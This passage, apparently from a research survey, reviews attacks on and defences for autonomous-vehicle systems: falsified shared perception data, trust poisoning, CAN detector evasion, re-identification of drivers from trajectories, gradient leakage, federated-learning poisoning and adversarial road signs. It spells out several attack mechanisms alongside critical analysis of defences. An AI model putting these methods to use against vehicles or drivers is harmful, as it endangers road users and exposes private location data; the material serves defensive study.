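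In late fusion, cars send only their detections, such as a box with a position, a size and a confidence value. The receiver can compare boxes from different cars but doesn't have the sensor data behind them. An attacker only has to send a false box, which Zhang and colleagues call a trivial attack.

### Excluding the outlier

Most defences compare the reports and exclude any sender that disagrees with the rest. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023) describes one called CAD, in which every car broadcasts a map of the occupied, free and invisible areas around it. If one car's map marks an area as free and another's marks it as occupied, at least one of the cars is faulty or malicious, and the receiver treats the area as unknown. The receiver then checks that every car in the shared detections stands on an occupied area of the merged map, and that every occupied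 area on the road has a detection.

Suppose a hijacked car falsely reports a cyclist behind a parked van. If a third car can see that the area is empty, its map shows that the report is false. If no other car can see the area, nobody can contradict the report, yet cars share data mainly to learn about areas they can't see. Zhang and colleagues argue that lies about blind spots usually do little harm because hidden areas tend to be far away. In the example they examined, the nearest false object was more than 20 metres from the victim. A false cyclist behind a nearby van would be an exception.

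*Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) introduces ROBOSAC, which uses the receiver's own detections as the reference. The receiver picks a random group of teammates, merges their data with its own and checks whether the result agrees with what it detects alone. If not, it tries another group. If one of four teammates sends false data, a random pair excludes it half of the time. If two do, only one pair in six excludes both, so the search takes longer.

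ROBOSAC compares the receiver's detections with and without its teammates' data. Its agreement score is the number of matching detections divided by the number of distinct detections across both sets. If the receiver detects nine objects and its teammates add a cyclist it cannot see, the score is 9/10. A phantom object added by a dishonest teammate gives the same score, so any threshold that accepts the cyclist also accepts the phantom.

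According to the 2026 survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)*, checks between vehicles should be a core system requirement. Two experiments from the same year suggest that this requirement should set limits on both missed attacks and wrongly excluded vehicles.

### A shift of half a metre

Zhang and colleagues' PosePert attack shifts the detected position of a real car near the victim by at most half a metre in each lidar scan, without adding or removing objects. If the shifts bring that car closer to the victim's lane, the victim's tracking software registers a sideways movement. Its prediction model may then forecast a lane change, causing the victim to brake unnecessarily. Shifts in the other direction can hide a real obstruction.

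A small shift is hard to detect because the false box still overlaps the true one. In this study, CAD reacted to conflicts of about 2.7 square metres. A 4-metre-long car that moves half a metre sideways covers only 2 square metres of new ground. Checks that compare whole feature grids have a similar problem, because the attack changes well under 1 per cent of the grid.

The attacker controls one car with a valid identity and has white-box access to the perception model. Such access is plausible if all the cars use the same model, since the attacker can inspect the copy in the hijacked car. The attacker does not know the victim's tracking, prediction or planning software and cannot see what the other cars are currently sending.

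Zhang and colleagues used two datasets. OPV2V comes from a simulator and has two to five cooperating vehicles per scene, while V2X-Real contains recordings from real vehicles and roadside units. In tests on single scans, with shifts of 0.5 to 2 metres, the attack moved the detected box close to the chosen position in 75 to 94 per cent of simulated cases and 76 per cent of real ones. Giving the victim a different perception model did not prevent the attack, which still succeeded in 87.5 per cent of cases in one such test.

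They then limited the shift to half a metre and repeated it over three scans. They counted a scene as dangerous if the victim's software predicted that the other car would come within 3 metres, close enough to trigger emergency braking. This happened in 19 to 50 per cent of the 102 simulated scenes, depending on the models and the attacker's knowledge, and the "up to 50%" in the paper's abstract refers to these scenes. It happened in three to five of the 45 real scenes (7 to 11 per cent).

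In a closed-loop test in CARLA, the victim braked on a clear road in 9 of 12 runs and lost about half its speed within a second on average. When the attack made a stopped car in the victim's lane appear to be outside it, the victim braked late in 4 of 10 runs. With so few runs, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, at 43 to 95 per cent for false braking and 12 to 74 per cent for late braking. Only the victim and the attacker shared data in this test, so there was no honest third car to contradict the attacker.

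Zhang and colleagues also proposed a defence called PoseGuard. It focuses on objects that could affect the car's driving decisions and checks whether the shared detection matches what the car detects alone. If the two differ, it compares the senders' features in the small area around the object. The table shows the share of attacks each check detected. LUCIA and MADE are existing checks that compare learned features.

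| Check | Shifts of 0.5–2 m, simulated | Shifts of 0.5–2 m, real | Up to 0.5 m, simulated | Up to 0.5 m, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | 47–73% | 22% | 5–13% | 6–7% |
| LUCIA | 7–10% | 7% | 5–9% | 4% |
| MADE | 8–9% | 7% | 7% | 6% |
| PoseGuard | 96–99% | 81% | 58–84% | 49–53% |

The researchers set every check to raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of honest cases. A check that raised alarms at random at that rate would also detect 5 per cent of attacks, and the existing checks detect only slightly more than that when the shifts are small.

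PoseGuard's advantage may not last. It mainly detects amplification, which the attacker uses to make false features outweigh those from honest cars. In the single-scan tests, a variant of the attack without amplification still succeeded in 42 to 68 per cent of cases, and PoseGuard caught only 9 to 15 per cent of these attacks. An adaptive attacker could accept the lower success rate to become much harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues say that PoseGuard is not a guaranteed solution.

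### When an honest car looks dishonest

As with the filters for federated learning, a stricter check detects smaller falsifications but also excludes more cars that have not been compromised. Suppose cars A, B and C report a van's distance from the kerb. A reports 1.0 metres, B reports 1.1 and C, which an attacker has hijacked, falsely reports 1.6. The receiver takes the median, 1.1, and excludes any car whose report differs from it by more than a set limit. A limit of 0.3 metres would exclude C, but a limit of 1 metre would not.

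Now suppose all three cars are honest, but someone has altered the van's shape so that C, from its angle, measures 1.6 metres. The receiver gets the same three numbers and again excludes C, this time wrongly. No limit can distinguish the two cases. If only C could see a cyclist behind the van, excluding C also removes the cyclist from the shared data.

Liu and colleagues call the deliberate use of this effect trust poisoning. Their attack, TrustFlip, uses an object that lidar detects as a vehicle from the side but tends to miss from directly behind. An honest car following the object reports nothing there, the others report a vehicle, and the defence attributes the conflict to the car that disagrees. The attacker doesn't need to send messages or hijack any car that shares data. Designing the object requires white-box knowledge of the perception model, the defence and its thresholds, but on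 the road the attacker needs only the layout and the approximate positions of the cars.

They tested the attack on 430 short scenes from OPV2V and on V2X-Real, where they inserted the object's simulated lidar returns into real recordings. The table gives the strongest result for each defence on OPV2V, and also for MATE on V2X-Real. MATE keeps a trust score for each car and lowers it when the car fails to report objects it should be able to see. The last column adds TrustReflect, the defence Liu and colleagues propose.

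| Defence | Honest car penalised, ordinary vehicle | Honest car penalised, attack object | Attack object, with TrustReflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATE, simulated | 13% | 88% | 29% |
| MATE, real recordings | 28% | 55% | 25% |
| MADE, simulated | 10% | 52% | 9% |
| LUCIA, simulated | 37% | 57% | 10% |
| CAD, simulated | not reported | 51% | 1% |

The CAD figures count conflicts at the object's position, which is slightly different from penalising a particular car. The middle columns also show that LUCIA gave an honest car less than a tenth of the weight in over a third of cases without an attack, so the attack raised that share by only about 21 percentage points.

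The effect on detection was smaller. The attack lowered average precision by up to 6.0 percentage points over the full dataset. Excluding the honest car from every scan in ordinary traffic lowered it by 4.8 to 10.6 points. But these figures are averages over all objects, so missing one cyclist whom no other car can see would hardly change them.

ROBOSAC rarely excluded the honest car, because one disputed object has little effect on its score for the whole scene. For the same reason, it had caught at most 5 per cent of Zhang and colleagues' attacks. A check that rarely excludes honest cars may therefore be insensitive to attacks as well.

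The physical evidence for trust poisoning is limited. Liu and colleagues built full-size versions of two basic shapes and scanned them on a closed road with everything stationary. As intended, the detector missed the shapes from behind and found them from the side. But these were not the optimised shapes from the main experiment, and the test did not include a group of moving cars sharing data about them.

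With TrustReflect, each car first applies the defence's test to its own perception. If an area looks suspicious, the car marks it as uncertain in its message, and receivers ignore that area when they calculate trust. In the example above, C would mark the van's position as uncertain and remain in the group. A dishonest car can do the same to avoid a penalty. The receivers would then ignore its false data for that area, but the car could also use the marking to hide a real cyclist that only it can see. Liu and colleagues exclude this kind of omission from their threat model.

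### A defence that trusts no vehicle

ROBOSAC assumes that the receiver's own sensor data is correct. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption because an attacker could inject false laser returns into the receiver's lidar. Its defence, PRBI, uses the previous scan as the reference. Traffic changes little between two scans, so the detections should mostly match. The match score for successive scans, the same kind that ROBOSAC uses, averaged about 0.8 without an attack and rarely exceeded 0.3 during one.

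When the score drops, PRBI splits all the cars, including the receiver, into two groups and compares each group's merged detections with the previous scan. A dishonest car has roughly an even chance of landing in either group. A group therefore contains none of k dishonest cars with a probability of about (1/2)ᵏ. If a share η of the checks succeeds, the estimated number of dishonest cars is

k = log₂(1/η)

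If a quarter of the checks succeed, for instance, there are probably two dishonest cars. PRBI then identifies them by keeping a record for each car, since a car that has never been in a successful group is probably dishonest. As the estimates improve, it stops splitting the cars at random and groups the most suspicious ones together.

Yu and colleagues tested PRBI on V2X-Sim, a simulated dataset, using groups of five vehicles in which one to four sent false data. The attacker had white-box access and altered the learned features. PRBI needed an average of 2.5 extra checks per scan, compared with 7.1 for ROBOSAC. It identified every vehicle that sent false data, but when there were two, it also misclassified 6 per cent of the other vehicles as sending it.

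With one common fusion model and two cars sending false data, average precision fell from 81 to 17 per cent under attack and rose to 69 per cent with PRBI. A car using only its own sensors scored 56 per cent, so sharing data was still worthwhile with PRBI. Across three types of attack, PRBI recovered 79 to 87 per cent of the lost precision, according to the paper's results table, although the abstract describes these figures as percentages of the precision before the attack.

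The defence assumes that the first scan is correct and relies on attacks causing a sudden change. A shift of half a metre, as in PosePert, would probably leave the false box close enough to the previous one to count as a match, although Yu and colleagues did not test this. The defence also takes longer with larger groups. At ten scans a second and with a fixed share of dishonest cars, the estimate settled after about 100 scans (10 seconds) for 15 vehicles and up to 500 scans (50 seconds) for 20.

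The three 2026 papers don't report how many cars on public roads merge perception data from other vehicles, so their success rates cannot be used to estimate present exposure. An attack that works in half of simulated scenes poses no risk to a car that receives no such data. Zhang and colleagues mention a radio standard and investment by companies such as Bosch, Huawei and Qualcomm, but they tested open-source research software, not industry systems. The results are more useful to developers deciding what data a future system should accept.

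### Detectors for network traffic

Learned models also check simpler messages for false data. Inside a car, the control units for the engine, brakes and steering exchange signals over a network called CAN, whose messages do not identify their sender. An intrusion detector learns how these signals normally vary and which ones change together. If engine torque jumps while the throttle stays still, for example, the detector should raise an alarm.

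In *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness*, Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) trained such a detector on 20 signals from a Kia Soul. They divided the recording into ten-second windows and inserted one second of random values into half of them. To test evasion, they gave the attacker white-box access and altered the false signals slightly until the detector classified them as normal. The table shows the detector's accuracy after three kinds of training.

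| Training data | Unaltered false data | Changed in one step | Changed in many steps | Smallest change that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False data only | 100% | 37% | 32% | 1% |
| With one-step examples | 98% | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| With difficult one-step examples | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The data are too narrow to support the apparent result that adversarial training solves the problem almost completely. They come from one 32-minute recording of one car. The test set contains only 189 windows, so an accuracy of 99.47 per cent amounts to a single error. Each window also overlaps the next by nine seconds. If Dang and colleagues split the windows at random, which the paper does not specify, about 96 per cent of the test windows share nine seconds with a training window. The detector could then score well by recognising stretches of that drive.

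The inserted values were also easy to detect, since random numbers rarely change as smoothly as a real signal. A better test would use other drives, other cars and attackers who imitate plausible driving.

Other experiments confirm that attackers can evade detectors, even without white-box access. Barletta, Caivano and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Trustworthy AI for Automotive Security in Multi-Domain Operations*, review a transfer attack developed on a substitute detector trained on different data. The attack lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 95 to 38 per cent for one detector and from 97 to 79 per cent for another. In an earlier study of their own, an attacker who could only query the detector reduced its accuracy by about 70 per cent.

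Overall accuracy does not show whether false alarms or missed attacks have increased. *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (2026) compared five detectors on another set of CAN recordings, changing messages only in ways the network's format allows. The detectors largely resisted attempts to provoke false alarms, but all five missed significantly more attacks, so a developer tracking only false alarms would have noticed little.

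Misbehaviour detectors for V2X messages learn to check whether a vehicle's reported position, speed and timing fit together. Many researchers test them on VeReMi, a set of simulated message logs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) uses five kinds of false data from VeReMi. A vehicle may report one fixed position, random positions, its true position plus a constant offset, random speeds, or correct values with a delay.

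Some of these false reports are much harder to detect than others. A car that reports random positions appears to jump hundreds of metres between messages, which a simple rule can detect. A constant offset is harder to detect because the reported movement still matches the speed. A detector can therefore have a good average over all types even if it misses most reports of the hardest type. For example, a detector that catches 99 per cent of each of four types and 20 per cent of the fifth averages 83 per cent across the five.

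A newer version, VeReMi NextGen, has 15 attacks, several driver profiles, and both city and motorway traffic, according to *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026). It also specifies which data to use for training and testing, which makes results easier to compare. Its designers insert the attacks into finished recordings, so the other vehicles cannot react to the false messages. A larger collection of messages also does not solve the constant offset problem. If a car always reports a position 3 metres to the left of its true one, the receiver needs a map, its own sensors or another vehicle's report to discover the error.

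## Experiments that recover private data

An attacker can learn about a driver without disrupting the vehicle or its models. Personal facts can leak from the recordings a company stores, the model it trained on them, and the updates that vehicles send during federated learning. Researchers have measured leaks from stored recordings many times, but there is far less evidence about leaks from trained driving models.

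### Why removing names does not anonymise a trajectory

Companies often replace names with random numbers before they share location data. Each number is still linked to a trajectory, a list of places and times. Anyone who knows a few places where a person was and when, perhaps from dated photographs, can search for trajectories that contain them all. If only one trajectory matches, it shows where else that person went.

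In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013) analysed 15 months of mobile-phone data from 1.5 million people. The locations were hourly and only as precise as the spacing of the phone antennas, but four points in place and time were enough to single out 95 per cent of people.

A rough calculation shows why so few points are enough. If one person in a thousand is near a given antenna in a given hour, one known point narrows 1.5 million people to 1,500, and a second, unrelated point narrows them to one or two. Real points are often related, because neighbours use the same roads and shops, so the attacker usually needs a few more.

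*How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) repeated the measurement on 100,000 trajectories from Japan. One point singled out about 13 per cent of people, two points about 97 per cent, and three nearly everyone. The dataset is much smaller than the one from 2013, which makes people easier to single out, so the higher figures don't show that anonymisation has become weaker. Large datasets don't remove the risk, however. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* puts it at 22 per cent or more, even when locations are rounded to about a square kilometre and times to about an hour, compared with the 5 per cent risk that a United Nations data centre accepts.

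*Investigating Vulnerabilities of GPS Trip Data to Trajectory-User Linking Attacks* (2025) found that people who often visit places where few others go are the most exposed to these attacks. A privacy mechanism that real data-donation projects use did not protect them reliably.

Vehicles' visible identifiers are a further weakness. New York taxi data contained poorly disguised taxi numbers, which researchers decoded. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* recounts how anyone could then see where celebrities went by combining the data with press photographs of them getting into numbered cabs.

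### Routes without GPS and drivers without names

A company might delete the GPS coordinates from its driving data and keep only signals such as speed and steering angle. *CANTraj* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this hides the route, using 776 drives by 94 people.

Speed multiplied by time gives distance, and the steering angle shows when the car turns, so an attacker who knows the starting point can estimate the car's position. Small errors accumulate, however. A 2-degree error in direction puts the estimate off by about 105 metres after 3 kilometres. A road map corrects most of this, because a right turn after 1.2 kilometres must have happened at a junction. Over five-minute stretches, the typical error was 921 metres without a map and 43 metres with one.

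The researchers counted a route as recovered if the estimate passed within 50 metres of at least 80 per cent of it. With a map and a known starting point and direction, the attack recovered 56 per cent of five-minute routes from speed alone and 87 per cent from speed and steering. The map-based attacks remained largely effective when the steering angle was rounded to the nearest 10 degrees, or the speed to the nearest metre per second.

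The need for a starting point is often only a weak limit. An insurer, for example, knows its customers' addresses, and an employer knows where the company car park is.

The same signals can identify who is driving. *DriveDNA* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2026) collected everyday drives from 465 people and trained models to judge whether two recordings came from the same driver. It tested the models on drivers who were not in the training data. The score in the table is the chance that the model rates a same-driver pair as more alike than a different-driver pair, so guessing would score 0.5. In the last column, both recordings in each pair come from the same type of car in similar driving conditions.

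| Input | All conditions | Matched conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple statistics of vehicle signals | 0.707 | 0.550 |
| Vehicle signals, best learned model | 0.935 | 0.811 |
| Forward video only | 0.937 | 0.675 |

Vehicle signals therefore contain a personal driving style, though part of the first score comes from the car and the conditions. The video score fell sharply when the conditions matched, but rose to 0.962 when the researchers compared only drivers of the same car model. They conclude that the video model mostly recognises places, because people repeatedly drive on their own usual roads. Blurring faces and number plates does not remove this information about location.

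The model would be less useful for finding one person in a large fleet than its score of 0.935 suggests. At the setting where the rates of false matches and missed matches were equal, it wrongly matched 12.7 per cent of different-driver pairs, so a search among 100,000 drivers would return roughly 12,700 wrong people.

Some published identification rates are also inflated. In *TEMPEST*, Musgrove, Powers and colleagues (2026) identified 45 truck drivers from one minute of driving signals and heart rate with 91.7 per cent accuracy. Each driver had made only one trip, and the test used the last fifth of it. On another dataset, with ten drivers and four trips each, accuracy on a trip left out of training was between 41 and 66 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. When the researchers split the same data at random, every deep-learning model they tested scored over 99 per cent. Neighbouring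 minutes of one trip resemble each other, so a random split mostly tests whether a model recognises the trip.

### What an attacker can learn from a trained model

Even if a company deletes its recordings and keeps only the model, a membership inference attack can determine whether a particular recording was in the training data. If a developer trained a fatigue detector only on patients with a sleep disorder, for example, confirming that someone's recording was used would reveal their diagnosis.

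The attack works because a model usually fits its training data a little better than new data. The attacker collects similar recordings and trains substitute models on some of them. The attacker then compares these models' losses on the recordings they were trained on with their losses on the rest, and uses the difference to set a threshold. Finally, the attacker runs the target's recording through the real model and classifies it as training data if the loss is below the threshold.

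Average accuracy is a poor measure of this attack. Imagine two attacks on a model, each tried on 100 people from the training data and 9,900 others:

| | Members flagged | Others flagged | Accuracy averaged over both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 55 of 100 | 4,455 of 9,900 | 55% |
| Attack B | 10 of 100 | about 10 of 9,900 | 55% |

Only about one in 80 of attack A's flags is correct, which makes them almost useless. Half of attack B's flags are correct, so it seriously exposes ten people. A test should therefore measure the share of members the attack finds (the true-positive rate) at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1 per cent.

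There is little evidence on how well membership inference works against driving and trajectory models. The experiments on routes and driving style attacked recordings rather than trained models, so their success rates don't show how reliably an attacker could tell whether a recording was used in training. Very large training sets probably make typical recordings hard to detect. An unusual trip may still be detectable, and an attacker with hundreds of recordings from one car can combine many weak signals. Developers who want to measure the risk will have to run membership attacks on their own models.

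### What an attacker can learn from an update

In federated learning, recordings stay in the car, but the model update sent to the server depends on them. In the simplest case, the server can recover the inputs exactly. Suppose a model with the score w·x + b is trained on a single example. The slope of the loss is some number g for the constant b and g·xᵢ for each weight wᵢ. If the server receives a slope of 2 for the constant and slopes of 0.6 and 0.2 for two weights, it can divide the we
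ights' slopes by 2 to get the inputs, 0.3 and 0.1.

For a deep network, the attacker instead searches for the image. Starting from a random one, the attacker computes the update it would cause, compares that with the update the car sent, and adjusts the image until the two match. This is called reconstruction from gradients, where the gradient is the full list of slopes. It is harder when an update covers many images, because the server receives only their combined effect, and harder still if the car trains for many steps before sending anything. Reconstructing a single image is therefore weak evidence that the attack would work on a fleet whose updates each summarise a day of driving.

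A server may be able to learn private information without recovering an image. In *Communication-Efficient Private Federated Reinforcement Learning with Post-Quantum Authentication for Vehicular Networks*, Salehi, Aras and colleagues (2026) tested whether updates reveal where a car starts its journeys. They simulated 50 vehicles that learned together how to choose fast routes. Each vehicle always started from the same road segment, one of ten, and all drove to the same destination.

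The attacker is the roadside unit that collects the updates. It follows the protocol but also tries to infer private data from the updates. For each update, it computes how the vehicle's model differs from the shared model in 60 standard traffic situations. It learns how these differences relate to vehicles' starting points from its own simulations, where these are known, and combines the evidence from successive training rounds.

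The researchers tested two protections. Both limit the change to each parameter and then send a single random bit for it. With independent bits, each vehicle draws its own random numbers. With paired bits, two vehicles use complementary random numbers so that their errors partly cancel in the average. The table shows how often the attacker named the right segment. Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time.

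| Rounds observed | No protection | Paired bits | Independent bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.0% | 13.3% | 11.3% |
| 50 | 76.7% | 14.7% | 10.7% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 30.0% | 22.0% |

Both protections greatly weakened the attack, but after 100 rounds it still did better than guessing against either one. Averaging many updates cancels random errors but leaves the starting point unchanged. A test that stopped after 50 rounds would have missed most of this effect.

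The figures are means of only three simulations, and the result for paired bits varied widely (standard deviation 10.6 percentage points). Real drivers also start from more than one place, which should make the attack harder, but a real home is a more sensitive secret than one of ten segments. The experiment did not test limiting and compressing the updates without randomness, so it does not show how much of the protection came from the randomness.

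### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy turns "the output reveals little about one person" into an inequality. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and let M be a randomised algorithm. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. δ is a tiny allowance, often 0.00001, for cases in which the main limit fails. With ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so if a result has a 10 per cent probability without a person's data, adding the data can raise that to at most about 27 per cent.

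The inequality also limits membership inference. If the guarantee covers everything one person contributed to a model, no attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent can find more than about 0.27 per cent of members at ε = 1. At ε = 5, the factor is 148 and the limit rises to about 15 per cent.

A value of ε means little unless the developer states what it covers. In the routing experiment, it covers one parameter in one round. At ε = 1, a vehicle sends a 1 with a probability between 27 and 73 per cent, depending on the parameter's value. The model has 29,653 parameters, and the privacy losses add up. Salehi and colleagues calculate that independent bits would need an ε of about 0.0012 per parameter to guarantee ε = 1 for one whole upload. They ran the origin attack with an ε of 0.3, about 250 times that value. The drop from 91.3 to 22.0 per cent was therefore measured against only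 one attack, and the formal guarantee for a whole upload at that setting is very weak.

The experiment measured the protection's effect on performance by the average travel time on the routes the model chose, with every update arriving safely. Without protection, the average was 112 seconds.

| ε per parameter | Paired bits | Independent bits | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 165 s | 207 s | 413 s |
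| 1 | 145 s | 188 s | 226 s |
| 5 | 126 s | 138 s | 165 s |

At ε = 1, travel took 29 per cent longer with paired bits and 68 per cent longer with independent bits. At ε = 0.3, the share of vehicles that reached their destination within the time limit fell from 90 per cent to 79 per cent with paired bits, 71 per cent with independent bits and 23 per cent with Gaussian noise, which adds random numbers from a bell curve to the parameters. Results varied considerably across the five runs, so the 29 per cent increase could be partly due to chance.

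Sending single bits also shrinks an upload from 114 to 9 kilobytes, so more uploads arrive over a patchy radio link. In a simulation with such a link, at ε = 1, the loss from using paired bits was only 9 per cent. These figures are for a small routing model, and the loss for a pedestrian detector would probably be different.

### Hiding updates also hides poisoning

The roadside unit could attack the vehicles because it received every update separately. Secure aggregation prevents this by revealing only the sum of the updates. Two vehicles agree on a secret random number; one adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. Each masked update looks like noise, but the masks cancel when the roadside unit adds the updates together. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers, can achieve the same result.

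Robust aggregation, such as taking the median, needs each vehicle's separate update, but secure aggregation gives the server only the total. If nine vehicles would each raise a parameter by 1 and a hijacked one would lower it by 50, the server receives −41, which looks wrong but does not show which vehicle to exclude. If the hijacked vehicle sends 1.3 instead, the total is 10.3, which does not look suspicious.

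Randomizing the bits can give a hijacked vehicle more influence than an honest one, even though the server still receives each vehicle's bits. In Salehi and colleagues' scheme, honest vehicles may change a parameter by at most 0.02. To compensate for the randomness, the server reads each bit as a larger change, which at ε = 0.3 is 0.134 up or down. A hijacked vehicle can ignore the randomness and always send the bit it prefers, which gives it almost seven times the influence an honest vehicle is allowed. The server cannot detect this from any single value, because honest uploads also consist of changes of 0.134. The published attacks on this scheme come from a curious server, so they do not measure this risk.

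Several proposals claim to provide privacy and poisoning checks together. In *SecureDyn-FL*, Soomro, Rehman and colleagues (2026) combine homomorphic encryption with a check that follows each participant's updates over time. They report up to 99 per cent accuracy in detecting attacks on Internet of Things devices, in experiments where up to half of the participants were malicious. They claim in the abstract to detect "stealthy and adaptive poisoning attacks", but their threat model excludes sophisticated adaptive attacks, participants who work together, a server that colludes with them, and a dishonest auditor. The accuracy figure therefore supports a much narrower claim than the one in the abstract. These exclusions matter for connected vehicles because a hijacked fleet would probably involve cooperating vehicles, and the privacy of an encrypted check depends on the trustworthiness of the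 party that runs it.

An earlier scheme, ShieldFL, compares the directions of encrypted updates. Soomro and colleagues cite accuracy gains of 30 to 80 per cent when it is used under poisoning attacks. Mia and Amini (2025) got a very different result in *An Empirical Analysis of Secure Federated Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Applications*, where they used ShieldFL's aggregation rule to train a traffic-light classifier. They simulated 20 vehicles, five of them malicious, and compared 14 aggregation rules against seven poisoning attacks.

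| Rule | No attack | Krum attack | Scaling attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.7% | 99.8% | 51.3% |
| ShieldFL | 81.4% | 2.9% | 66.2% |
| FLTrust | 98.6% | 98.5% | 98.2% |

The Krum attack shifts malicious updates by a calculated distance, while the scaling attack plants a backdoor and enlarges the updates that carry it. Under the Krum attack, ShieldFL did far worse than no defence. Poor settings may explain this, since ShieldFL also did badly without an attack, but a developer could choose poor settings too.

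FLTrust looks more promising. The server trains on its own small dataset and gives more weight to vehicles whose updates point in a similar direction. It kept at least 98 per cent accuracy under all seven attacks, including one aimed at FLTrust itself. Mia and Amini then ran it with multiparty computation, in which several servers each hold a part of every update that is meaningless on its own. For example, an update of 1.3 might be split into 5.1 on one server and −3.8 on another. The servers can carry out the whole FLTrust calculation, including the comparisons, by exchanging more random-looking numbers, and none of them has access to the original 1.3. Training took longer to reach the same accuracy.

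This removes much of the conflict, because the check still uses every individual update. But overall accuracy does not show whether a backdoor responds to its trigger, so the table cannot rule out a backdoor that barely affects accuracy. FLTrust may also give little weight to updates from an honest car driving in snow if the server's own dataset contains no snow. The privacy also depends on the servers staying independent, because a manufacturer that controls all of them can put the parts back together.

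## Road tests on production vehicles

Researchers have tried most of the attacks described so far only on public models, in simulators or on small robots. A production car runs a model that outsiders cannot inspect, and other software decides what to do with the model's output. Testing such cars is expensive, because researchers have to buy, borrow or rent each one and find a place where a mistake will hurt nobody. The results of the few tests so far have differed from those in the laboratory.

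### Four cars and thirty combinations

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide road signs from four car models of 2023 and 2024. They used three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, which change a sign's surface so that a recogniser no longer detects it. These were transfer attacks, prepared on two public detection models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, then printed and used against the cars.

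The code for the original attacks was not public, so all three had to be rebuilt. Under the original conditions, the rebuilt versions succeeded about as often as the originals or more often, which makes it unlikely that poor copies explain the results on the cars.

Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise 25 mph speed limit signs, with one car recognising both. This gives five pairs of car and sign, which make 30 combinations with the three attacks and two public models. The researchers ran each combination three times, and each one worked either every time or never. The table counts the combinations that worked.

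| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Stop sign, car 1 | Stop sign, car 2 | Speed limit sign, cars 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 6 |

Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations had no effect, giving an overall success rate of 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers. The laboratory and road rates did not differ by a constant factor across attacks. RP2 had the lowest laboratory rate, yet one of its two versions hid the stop sign from car 2 in every run. FTE had the highest laboratory rate, and its inventors had reported success against a production car, but it never worked in these tests.

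Wang and colleagues informed all four manufacturers and agreed with them to keep the models anonymous. They name five candidates (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson), one of which they did not test, so owners cannot tell whether their own car is car 2.

They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. "At least" is too strong, because that figure counts every car sold by all five brands, including one brand they did not test, and assumes that all of a brand's models behave like the one they tested.

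### A sign the car has already stored

The averages of 51.6 and 6.67 per cent also measure different things. The 51.6 per cent figure measures success per model, mostly as the share of images in which a public model misses the sign. The 6.67 per cent figure measures success per vehicle function, as the share of runs in which the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. The driver needs to see a stop sign displayed before reaching it, but a new speed limit applies only once the car has passed the sign, which is when the tested cars displayed it.

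Wang and colleagues found a design they call spatial memorization, which operates between the model and the display. Once the car detects a sign, its software stores the sign's type and position until the car has passed it. They tested this by showing a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hiding it for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then driving past the place where it had been. Cars 2, 3 and 4 still had the sign in memory every time, even after 60 seconds. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one image to the next, typically keeps a lost object for no more than three seconds.

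This memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to invent one. Suppose the car has n separate chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and an attack succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others. To hide a real sign, the attack must succeed every time, because a single detection is enough to store the sign. To invent a sign, it only has to succeed once:

hiding: pⁿ

inventing: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

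If an attack has a 90 per cent chance of success on each of ten images, independently, it hides an object in all ten about 35 per cent of the time and invents one in at least one image almost 100 per cent of the time. A laboratory that reported only the success rate per image would give 90 per cent for both.

In practice, the chances are not independent. Two images taken a moment apart look much alike, so a pattern that fails in one will probably fail in the next. If all ten images always gave the same result, hiding and inventing would both succeed 90 per cent of the time. The formulas assume that the images are fully independent, and a real approach falls between these two extremes.

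Success also varies with distance, which an average does not show. When Wang and colleagues tested FTE on the public model they had prepared it for, it hid the stop sign in 88.9 per cent of images from less than 5 metres but in only 3.1 per cent from 15 to 20 metres. The average over 30 metres was 47.5 per cent. A car with memory would probably detect the sign where the attack is weak and keep it in memory. Their version of the hiding formula, which treats each stretch of road separately, gives a success rate of 5.2 per cent.

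The same calculation can change which attack looks more dangerous. SIB can hide signs or invent them, and hiding worked in more images. But for whole approaches, when the attack transfers to other public models, the calculation gives 12.4 per cent for hiding and 64.2 per cent for inventing.

A developer could require several detections before the software stores a sign, but this would make it harder to fake a sign and easier to hide a real one. Suppose the software checks for a sign ten times during each approach and needs three detections. A pattern that passes for a sign in 5 per cent of checks would then succeed in about 1 per cent of approaches, compared with 40 per cent if one detection were enough. But an attack that hides a real sign in 90 per cent of checks would succeed in 93 per cent of approaches instead of 35 per cent.

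### Memory does not explain the whole gap

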